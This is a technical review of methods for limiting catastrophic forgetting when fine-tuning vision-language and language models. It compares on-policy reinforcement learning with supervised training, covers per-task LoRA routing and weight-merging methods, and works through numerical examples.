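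GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers a_i from the current model and gives each a reward r_i, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then computes an advantage for each answer and moves the weights along a weighted sum of gradients:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

update ∝ Σ A_i ∇ log π(a_i | x)

Here π(a_i | x) is the probability that the current model assigns to answer a_i for question x. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the current model and a frozen reference model, measured on the current task's questions.

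### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on single tasks. They trained the text-only Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each approach's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Scores on other abilities barely changed as the model learned the new task with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised training, most sharply after training on mathematics.

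Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or higher for the language models. Li and colleagues removed most of the forgetting in a supervised VLM by using a rate of 10⁻⁶, so lower rates might have improved the supervised results here too. But the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot little even at the higher rates.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a sequence of seven visual tasks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows final accuracy on those tasks, the average drop from each task's best accuracy, and scores on two held-out benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning. ReMax, another reinforcement learning method, compares the reward for a sampled answer with that for the model's most likely answer.

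| Training | Mean final accuracy | Average drop | MMMU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised, in sequence | 54.0 | 10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
| Supervised, joint | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 60.0 | 2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| ReMax, in sequence | 53.9 | 3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 |

GRPO nearly matched joint training on the seven tasks and slightly improved both held-out scores. ReMax also trains on the model's own answers, but it lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12 points, so training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that it keeps its pretrained abilities.

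The comparison favours GRPO because the supervised runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the GRPO runs used 10⁻⁶. In Li and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was severe at the higher rate and mild at the lower one. GRPO also learned some material less well. On questions about pathology images, it raised accuracy from 21.8% to only 41.3%, while supervised training reached 62.2%.

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how learning rate and training length affect forgetting when Qwen2.5-VL is fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled photos. With supervised training, high learning rates improved accuracy on the training domain but caused catastrophic forgetting elsewhere. GRPO caused little forgetting at any setting. This suggests that supervised training with carefully chosen settings can avoid much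 of the forgetting, but that GRPO is less sensitive to those settings.

The same paper tests whether the damage reaches the vision encoder. After training Qwen2-VL on a spatial reasoning task, the researchers took out the encoders and retrained them separately. The encoder from the supervised model still did worse than the original, while the one from the GRPO model did about as well.

### Why would it forget less?

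The KL penalty directly limits drift, but it can't be the main reason that GRPO retains earlier tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty in their main experiments, and when Lai and colleagues removed it from GRPO, mean final accuracy barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.5%. The penalty still seems useful, because without it training became unstable on the last three tasks and they had to restart it several times. The model's score on the hallucination test POPE also fell from 86.6 before training to 74.2 when it reasoned before answering.

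Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in two other ways: it learns from the model's own answers, and it can push the model away from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences on the science task:

| Method | Whose answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model's | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model's | No |
| SimPO | Other sources' | Yes |
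| Supervised training | Other sources' | No |

The two methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, while the other two caused much more. Learning from wrong answers had little effect on forgetting. These results are good evidence that on-policy training is important for limiting forgetting, at least on this task.

Their explanation is that on-policy training finds a solution close to the original model's outputs. Suppose a model looking at two birds answers "two" with probability 0.3, "2" with probability 0.1 and something wrong the rest of the time. Supervised training on "2" pushes all the probability onto that answer, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. A method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and refits the model to them would give "two" a probability of 0.75 and "2" a probability of 0.25. This preserves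 their relative likelihood, and the divergence is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised policy-gradient method reaches the correct solution with the smallest such divergence. They acknowledge that a neural network may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee it.

A test of the link between KL divergence and forgetting used a small network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could succeed in many ways. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence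 accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

They then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's outputs and used it for supervised training. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that supervised training can also preserve old abilities when its target answers are close to the original network's outputs.

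Output drift was also related to gradient conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the weight change at each step with the gradient of the clothing loss. Steps that caused larger shifts in the digit outputs tended to point more strongly in the direction that raised the clothing loss. The reason for this relationship is still unclear.

Lai and colleagues favour a different explanation. Supervised training keeps pushing the model toward the reference answer even when the question is far too hard for it, while GRPO makes no update if every sampled answer gets the same reward. They suggest that skipping these updates avoids arbitrary weight changes that could damage existing abilities.

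One of their own results fits this poorly. When they removed questions that the model never answered correctly in a few attempts, which cut the data by roughly half, the average drop grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If these questions cause few useful updates and some harmful ones, removing them should not increase forgetting. However, some of the removed questions may have become learnable later in training, so the test isn't decisive.

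### Robot control

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found very little forgetting in robot-control models built on pretrained VLMs. They trained the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT on a sequence of simulated tasks, using GRPO and LoRA but no replay or other protection against forgetting. Average forgetting across three groups of tasks was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points, where a negative value means that performance on earlier tasks improved. Methods designed to prevent forgetting brought little benefit, and several slowed learning. For example, the final success rate on the first group was 66.1% with EWC and 81.2% without it.

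They then changed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Training | Final success | Forgetting | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised instead of GRPO | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| All weights instead of LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| A network with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

Supervised training caused the most forgetting, but reinforcement learning without LoRA also did badly. The small network's forgetting score looks mild only because it is measured from the end of each task's own training stage, which excludes earlier losses. The network's average success rate was about 67% before the sequence began, and it lost most of that ability.

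The result without LoRA is surprising because Lai and colleagues trained every weight of their VLM with GRPO and saw little forgetting. Low rank doesn't seem to explain why the robot model forgot so little with LoRA. At rank 512, LoRA produced weight changes with nearly the same average effective rank as full training, yet the model lost only 0.6 points. Full training changed the weights about ten times as much, measured by the sum of the singular values of the changes, which may be why it caused more forgetting.

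### Reinforcement learning on newer tasks

Luo and colleagues built MRCL partly because they suspected that the tasks in Lai and colleagues' sequence were too familiar to the model. On MRCL's five newer tasks, reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates according to the probability of the whole answer instead of each token, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method.

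| Training | Mean accuracy when learned | Mean final accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Every reinforcement learning method caused less forgetting than supervised training, but navigation accuracy still fell from 85.9% to 43.2% with GSPO. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't prevent forgetting by itself.

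Familiar data may not be the only reason that earlier results looked better. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, five times the rate in Lai and colleagues' experiments. Their supervised model also learned to answer directly, while the reinforcement learning models reasoned first. The gap between supervised training and the other methods therefore reflects answer style as well as training method.

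### KL on the right inputs

Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty has the same weakness as distillation on the new task's inputs, because it doesn't directly limit changes in the answers to old questions. Their bound on forgetting, already mentioned in connection with distillation, is

fall ≤ B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of scores, H the maximum answer length and D the average divergence per token on old questions. The proof has three main steps:

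1. The expected score can change by at most B times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between whole answers.
3. The divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, which is H × D on average.

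With scores between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and D = 0.0002, the fall can't exceed √(100 × 0.0002 / 2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. MRCL allows answers of up to 2,048 tokens, so the same guarantee would require a D of about 0.00001.

The results in *RL's Razor* don't contradict this argument. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that started from the same weights and trained on the same task, so a larger shift on that task could easily go with a larger shift elsewhere. There is less reason to expect this in a sequence that moves from medical images to navigation. Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting the KL penalty, but that paper's central finding concerns the divergence measured in models trained without one.

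The ordinary penalty also performed better in their experiments than their argument implies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO had a higher final accuracy with the penalty than without it (52.2% versus 48.5%). On the 2-billion-parameter model, its final accuracy was lower with the penalty (42.3% versus 44.3%) because it had learned the tasks less well. But both models lost less accuracy after learning when the penalty was used, by four to five points. The penalty therefore reduced forgetting, but it also impaired learning to a degree that varied between models.

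### CPO's penalty on weight changes

A developer without the old data can't measure D, so CPO (continual policy optimization) penalises changes to selected weights. After each task, it marks the weights that moved furthest in each of the model's weight matrices. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it marks 2.5% of each matrix and adds them to those from earlier tasks. While the next task trains, the loss is

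L = L_RL + (λ/M) Σ |θ_i − θ_old,i|

The sum covers the M marked weights, θ_old holds their values at the end of the previous task, and λ is 100. CPO is similar to RegLoRA but applies to the full model and to reinforcement learning.

Luo and colleagues justify the selection with the Fisher matrix. They show that weights with large Fisher values should move further during training if other factors affecting movement are similar across weights. Their proof assumes plain gradient descent, but they train with AdamW, a version of Adam, so a weight with large gradients won't necessarily move further.

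The selection works well in practice, as their comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model shows:

| Penalty added to GSPO | Mean accuracy when learned | Mean final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Absolute change, random weights | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| L2 penalty, weights that moved most | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Absolute change, weights that moved most | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Protecting randomly chosen weights barely helped, so the choice of weights matters. The form of the penalty matters too. Because an L2 penalty squares each change, it pulls only weakly on weights that have moved a little, and Luo and colleagues found that many small changes remained. The comparison leaves out a penalty on every weight, which gave nearly two thirds of RegLoRA's gain.

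CPO also reduced drift on earlier tasks, where the bound requires it. Luo and colleagues checked this with old-task data and found much lower KL divergence with CPO than with GSPO. The benefit was smaller on the 2-billion-parameter model, where CPO reached a final accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 49.9% for GSPO, and accuracy still fell by 11.5 points after the model learned the tasks.

On the held-out suite, CPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 59.5 to 64.3, while GSPO lowered it to 50.9. Three mathematics benchmarks account for about four fifths of CPO's net gain, and the training sequence included geometry. CPO preserved most of the tested abilities and improved some. Despite the higher average, though, the CPO-trained model's score on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes, fell by 19 points, from 68.2 to 49.4. On the same benchmark,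 the 8-billion-parameter model lost only five points, and the smallest model improved slightly.

### Choosing among correct answers

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found that equally correct answers can pull a model away from its old behaviour by very different amounts. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 kinds of object in ten stages, with five pictures of each. They measured each sampled answer's drift as the average rise in log-probability per token since the previous stage. The differences in drift among answers with the same reward grew as training went on.

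The researchers then changed the rewards in groups where every answer was correct. Rewarding only the answers with below-average drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with above-average drift made it worse. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone that drift contributes to forgetting.

Their method, RaPO (retention-aware policy optimization), turns drift into a smoother reward:

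total reward = task reward + 0.5 × exp(−20 × drift)

The formula treats negative drift as zero. Two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.05 would have total rewards of 1.41 and 1.18, so training would favour the first. RaPO also divides the advantages by a running average of the rewards' standard deviation, which prevents sudden changes in the size of updates between tasks.

| Training on 200 object classes | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
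|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.5% | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 74.7% | 20.0 |
| RaPO | 85.9% | 4.7 |
| GRPO, joint training | 91.5% | – |

RaPO also helped with video classification and object detection. When the classes stayed the same and only the style of the images changed, there was little forgetting to prevent. Even supervised training lost only 1.3 points on DomainNet, a dataset that includes photos, drawings and paintings.

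An ordinary KL penalty had only a modest effect in these experiments. Lou and colleagues explain that it limits drift overall but doesn't change which of two correct answers receives the larger advantage. RaPO also pushes the model toward the answers with less drift when every answer in a group is correct, a case in which GRPO makes no update from the rewards.

RaPO measures drift on the new task's images, which is risky if Luo and colleagues are right. It may work here because the model's task at every stage is to name an object in an image, so new inputs resemble old ones. A sequence like MRCL, where the questions and answers change much more between tasks, would be a harder test.

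## Separate modules and merged weights

Most of the methods described so far train one set of weights and try to limit the damage from each new task. A developer can instead give each task its own weights, or train a separate copy of the model for each task and combine the copies afterwards.

### One LoRA per task and a router

The simplest way to use separate modules is to freeze the original model and train a new LoRA for each task, so training on counting can't change the LoRA trained on birds. But the system then needs a router to choose which LoRA to attach for each question.

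In MR-LoRA, a method from Zhao and colleagues, the VLM itself is the router. For each of the five MLLM-CL domains, the developer stores a LoRA, a short description of its specialty and 20 image-question pairs. After each new domain, the developer trains a router LoRA on all the stored pairs. Answering a question takes two runs:

1. With the router LoRA attached, the model reads the image, the question and the list of descriptions, and outputs the letter of one of them.
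2. The program attaches the LoRA for that letter, and the model answers the question.

With separate rank-128 LoRAs, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached a mean final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 28.5% for plain sequential LoRA. Merging a rank-8 LoRA into the model after each task did almost as well as routing between separate rank-8 LoRAs, so separate storage may not be the most important factor.

With 20 pairs per domain, the router chose the matching LoRA for 92% to 100% of the questions in each domain. With 10 pairs, it sent 31% of the medical questions to the wrong LoRA, and medical accuracy fell from 62.7% to 54.3%. If the misrouted questions were of average difficulty, these figures imply that the model answered about 64% of medical questions correctly with the medical LoRA and 33% with another one, which is not much better than the untrained model's 28%.

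When tasks are related, the router can choose the wrong LoRA without reducing accuracy. In the ability sequence, it sent only half of the text-reading questions to the text-reading LoRA, yet accuracy was 35.0%, the same as with that LoRA alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the LoRAs for mathematics and for using screens had also learned to read text.

They also argue that the router's wrong choices can help, because the routed system scored 52.5% on science while the science LoRA alone scored 50.2%. Another of their results makes this doubtful. With 100 pairs per domain, the router chose the science LoRA for 98.7% of science questions, and accuracy rose to 54.4%. Even if the system got every misrouted question right, the science LoRA must have scored at least about 53% alone, so the 50.2% probably comes from a different training run.

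*Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a router that needs no stored examples. Each LoRA gets a vector v, and its contribution for a layer input u becomes σ(v·u)BAu, where the sigmoid function σ outputs a number between 0 and 1. The developer trains v on that LoRA's own task. For each token, the system combines the few LoRAs that match best. The weakness is that v is trained without inputs from other tasks, so nothing in training directly pushes σ(v·u) to be low for those inputs.

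### Mixtures of LoRA experts

In a mixture of LoRA experts, no expert belongs to a particular task. A small router R, trained along with the experts, weights their contributions in each layer:

output = Wx + Σ R_i(x) B_i A_i x

R is usually zero for all but a few experts, which keeps the amount of computation low. But if the counting task uses an expert that the bird task relied on, training on counting can overwrite that expert. Training can also change the router. On the MLLM-CL domains, the mixture MoELoRA ended at 25.0%, below plain LoRA.

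In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) tried to make the experts specialise by starting each from a different part of the pretrained weights, from the strongest components to the weakest. They trained on one medical dataset and then on pathology questions. Plain LoRA lost over 50% of its original accuracy on the first dataset, an ordinary mixture of experts lost over 20%, and their version lost about 5%. The test covered only two tasks, both medical.

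### Growing the existing layers

Adila and colleagues add capacity inside the model's MLP layers. They duplicate the matrix W₁ that feeds the hidden features, and give each copy half of the output matrix W₂:

W₁ → [W₁ W₁], W₂ → [½W₂; ½W₂]

If a feature has value 4 and output weight 3, it contributes 12. After the expansion, two copies contribute 4 × 1.5 = 6 each, so the output is unchanged. The developer then freezes the original half and trains the new one, which starts with pretrained features instead of random numbers.

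The guarantee holds only at the start of training. If training raises the new copy's output weight from 1.5 to 2, the total becomes 6 + 8 = 14 for every input with that feature, including old ones, because there is no router to switch the new copy off.

In tests on the text-only, 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the expanded model learned new tasks about as well as the fully fine-tuned one. It also kept nearly all of its accuracy on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. Full fine-tuning on translation or on judging entailment cut that accuracy to almost zero. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the fully fine-tuned model had probably stopped answering in the required form. The learning rate was also very high at 10⁻³, a thousand times the rate at which full fine-tuning caused little forgetting in Li and colleagues' VLM. The comparison therefore probably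 exaggerates the benefit of expanding the model.

Growing every layer adds new weights equal to about 60% of the original model. Growing only the 9 or 10 layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning halves that increase and gives similar results. Even so, repeating the expansion for every task would soon make the model much larger.

### When tasks overlap

Separate modules suit tasks with little in common. In *Beyond Disjoint Tasks*, Xu, Su and colleagues built three sequences of ten tasks from the same six datasets, so that classification, question-answering and captioning tasks recur. They tested their own method, SOCiaL, and *HiDe-LLaVA* (2025), which chooses a LoRA by comparing an input's features with a stored average for each task, and fuses the tasks' LoRAs in some layers. The table shows average final scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

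| What the tasks share | Untrained | HiDe-LLaVA | EWC | SOCiaL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some datasets | 27.2 | 42.7 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 70.6 |
| All datasets, within each kind of task | 26.2 | 34.0 | 65.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| Datasets and some identical examples | 23.0 | 38.8 | 59.5 | 69.3 | 62.8 |

EWC, which has one set of weights and no router, did far better than HiDe-LLaVA. One likely reason is that when datasets recur, training on later tasks also trains the shared weights on earlier ones, much as replay does.

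To determine which LoRAs to merge, SOCiaL models each task's image and text features as a Gaussian mixture, a small set of bell-shaped clusters. If two tasks overlap, with at least 60% of each one's inputs falling within the other's usual range, it merges their LoRAs and briefly trains the result on the current task. This cut the number of LoRAs from ten to six in the first sequence and to three in the others. With a 70% threshold, accuracy on the first sequence dropped to 41.8%.

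SOCiaL averages the products BA, since averaging B and A separately can destroy an update. For example, if one LoRA has b = a = 1 and another has b = a = −1, both products are 1, but the averaged factors are zero, and so is their product. For two classification tasks, averaging the factors gave 65.5% accuracy and averaging the products gave 69.9%. Brief training afterwards raised this to 86.8%, a much larger gain than that from averaging the products instead of the factors.

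Xu and colleagues partly blame routing for HiDe-LLaVA's results. On the second sequence, a router that compares inputs with task averages chose the right task only 29.7% of the time, while SOCiaL's router scored 100%. The two scores were probably calculated differently, because no router could reliably distinguish tasks that sample the same datasets at random. For SOCiaL, choosing any task in the same merged group presumably counted as correct. The simpler router would score about 99% by that standard, because when it erred it nearly always confused tasks within the same group, so merging the LoRAs seems to have made routing easy.

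The same paper reports only 21.9% for MR-LoRA on the first sequence, which is worse than the untrained model. Its reproduction of MR-LoRA may have been faulty, because it also scored 29.5% on CoIN, where the untrained model gets 54.2% and simple routers find the right task about 90% of the time.

### Averaging old and new weights

Merging can also produce a single model that needs no router. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which blends the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

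θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Suppose the original weights are (0, 0), the fine-tuned weights are (1, 1), the old loss is ½(10x² + 0.1y²) and the new loss is ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²].

| α | Weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |

The halfway point keeps three quarters of the improvement on the new task and removes three quarters of the damage to the old one. Both losses are quadratic, so the last part of the move does the most damage and brings the least improvement.

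Averaging the weights of two models works when the models are linearly mode-connected, meaning that loss stays low all along the line between them in weight space. The WiSE-FT experiments found this for CLIP and its fine-tuned versions. A shared starting point helps because corresponding weights still have similar functions. Two networks trained from different random weights may store the same feature in different places, so averaging them would mix unrelated features. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to text-only models, blending early and late fine-tuning checkpoints to combine the varied answers of the early ones with the accuracy of the late ones.

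Averaging can fail when the models' weights are far apart, because the line between them may cross a region of high loss. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), a halfway blend was no longer close to the best choice for CLIP models trained with altered images, possibly because training had moved them out of the original model's low-loss region. Averaging can also fail when tasks require opposite updates. If the bird task requires a weight to rise by 1 and the counting task requires it to fall by 1, the average leaves the weight unchanged and helps neither task. MERIT's averaging works best when the updates differ but a compromise between them lowers the loss on both tasks.

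### AdaDARE-γ: keeping a tenth of the changes

Xie, Yang and colleagues, in *AdaDARE-γ*, build on a merging method called DARE. DARE sets a random 90% of the weight changes from fine-tuning to zero and multiplies the rest by ten, so each change keeps its original value on average. AdaDARE-γ is more likely to keep a change δ_i if it is large and affects the new task's outputs strongly:

chance of keeping δ_i ∝ |δ_i| √H_ii

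H_ii measures curvature and is computed from 128 examples of the new task. The method divides each surviving change by its chance of being kept, multiplies the result by γ = 0.5, and adds it to the original weight.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on Flickr30k captions and on OK-VQA questions, then tested it on eight other benchmarks. The Model-Tailor method keeps a tenth of the weight changes from fine-tuning and adjusts them to make up for the changes it discards.

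| Model | Other benchmarks | Flickr30k | Other benchmarks | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 12.2 | 66.0 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned | 59.6 | 93.2 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| DARE | 60.2 | 91.9 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Model-Tailor | 64.2 | 91.9 | 64.4 | 54.9 |
| AdaDARE-γ | 65.6 | 90.1 | 64.7 | 57.2 |

AdaDARE-γ lost little on the other benchmarks and kept most or all of the gain from fine-tuning. Much of that gain probably came from learning the answer format. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.02% on OK-VQA but 78.5% on the similar VQAv2 benchmark, a gap too large to be explained by missing knowledge alone.

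It is also unclear how much choosing which weight changes to keep contributes. On average, AdaDARE-γ with γ = 0.5 gives the same weights as WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. DARE has no γ, so its average is the fully fine-tuned model, and it forgot almost as much as that model. Xie and colleagues don't report a plain halfway blend of the original and fine-tuned weights, which might have preserved the other abilities just as well as AdaDARE-γ. They found, however, that models learned the new task better with their selection than with random selection when both used γ = 1, especially when few changes were kept.

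### MERGETUNE: training towards a better blend

*MERGETUNE* continues training after fine-tuning has finished. It looks for new weights w that have a low-loss line both to the original CLIP weights w₁ and to the fine-tuned weights w₂:

L(w) = L_new(w) + λ‖w − w₁‖² + β × average of L_new along the line from w₂ to w

The middle term penalizes distance from the original weights as a proxy for the pretraining loss. Like Dynamic Gradient Guidance, it treats weight changes in every direction as equally harmful.

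In one test, CLIP learned half the classes in each of 11 datasets from a few examples and was then tested on both halves. Starting from CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, MERGETUNE raised accuracy on the unseen classes from 63.2% to 74.0%, almost the original CLIP's 74.2%, while accuracy on the learned classes fell from 82.7% to 80.8%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 71.7 to 77.2. Merging CoOp with CLIP gave a harmonic mean of only 70.6 with DARE and 66.3 with TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts in sign.

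Most of this gain may come from the distance penalty. With β = 0, MERGETUNE reduces to the existing method KgCoOp, which already reached 77.0. Applying the full method to KgCoOp's result raised the score to 78.0, so the search for a low-loss line seems to help, but much less than the comparison with CoOp suggests.

A second test fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet and measured accuracy on five harder image sets, including sketches.

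| Model | ImageNet | Harder sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| MERGETUNE | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| MERGETUNE, then WiSE-FT | 82.2 | 62.9 |

WiSE-FT is a sensible method to try first. It needs no further training, and it achieved about four fifths of MERGETUNE's gain on the harder sets and did slightly better on ImageNet.

### ConDU: one stored model, many task versions

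Averaging works less well as tasks accumulate, because each task's weight changes shrink unless other tasks change the weights in the same direction. *Enhanced Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models with Model Fusion* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConDU, which merges the changes but stores enough extra information to recover an approximation of each task's changes.

ConDU fine-tunes the original CLIP separately on each task and records the weight changes. For each weight, it adds up the changes from all tasks, takes the sign of the sum, and keeps the largest change with that sign. For each task, it also stores a scaling factor that restores the average size of the changes and a mask with one bit per weight showing whether the task's change had the chosen sign.

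Suppose fine-tuning on birds changes two weights by (3, −1) and fine-tuning on counting changes them by (1, 2). Both sums are positive, so the merged change is (3, 2).

| Task | True change | Mask | Scale | Recovered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | 4/3 | (4, 0) |
| Counting | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 3/5 | (1.8, 1.2) |

The weights ConDU recovers for old tasks are only approximate. It merges them with the weights for each new task, so errors could build up.

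If the user specifies the task, ConDU applies that task's version. Otherwise, it compares the image with stored class averages and adds up the outputs of the five best-matching versions. The table shows results on MTIL's first task order, with the task specified for datasets already learned.

| Method | Transfer | Mean final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 83.6 |
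| ConDU | 70.8 | 87.1 |
| A separate model per task | – | 89.2 |

Gao and colleagues report that ConDU beats the original CLIP's zero-shot score by 5.5 points, but the CLIP average includes a difficult aircraft dataset that ConDU's Transfer average leaves out. On the same ten datasets, the gain is 1.4 points. ConDU's final accuracy was 86.4% when it had to identify the task from the image. On the other task order it was 85.6%, compared with 87.7% for Peng and colleagues' projection method, which keeps a single set of weights, and 72.2% for WiSE-FT.

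Without the masks, the merged weights had a Transfer score of 47.1, far below the original CLIP's. Gao and colleagues accept this and describe the merged model as compressed storage. ConDU takes 1,378 megabytes for eleven tasks, compared with 6,279 for eleven full models. With LoRA, it saves less space, reducing storage from 984 megabytes to 621.

### Has a system that stores every module avoided forgetting?

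One answer is yes, because the system responds to questions about birds as well after the counting stage as it did before. MR-LoRA uses only the image and question to choose a module, so the user doesn't need to know that modules exist.

The other answer is that the system has only stored a separate module for each task. Each module learned its task from the same starting point, so none had to retain an earlier task while learning a new one. Asking how many birds of one species are in a photo requires both counting and recognizing the species, but MR-LoRA can attach only one module. The router does have to learn in sequence, and MR-LoRA protects it from forgetting by replaying stored examples from every domain. Forgetting is still a problem, but in a much smaller part of the system.

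An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that storing a task's weights isn't enough to preserve accuracy on it. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SOCiaL's accuracy on the second task in its first sequence fell from 93.2% to 2.3% when the eighth task was added, then recovered to 91.6% after the ninth. SOCiaL keeps the original LoRAs, so the weights for the second task still existed during the drop, and the fault must have been in the merging or the routing.

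Forgetting is usually defined as a loss of performance, so that system forgot the task and then recovered it. By the same definition, a routed system whose scores hold up has avoided forgetting. But its success is weak evidence about whether one set of weights can learn tasks in sequence, and the system has to keep growing to preserve what it learns.
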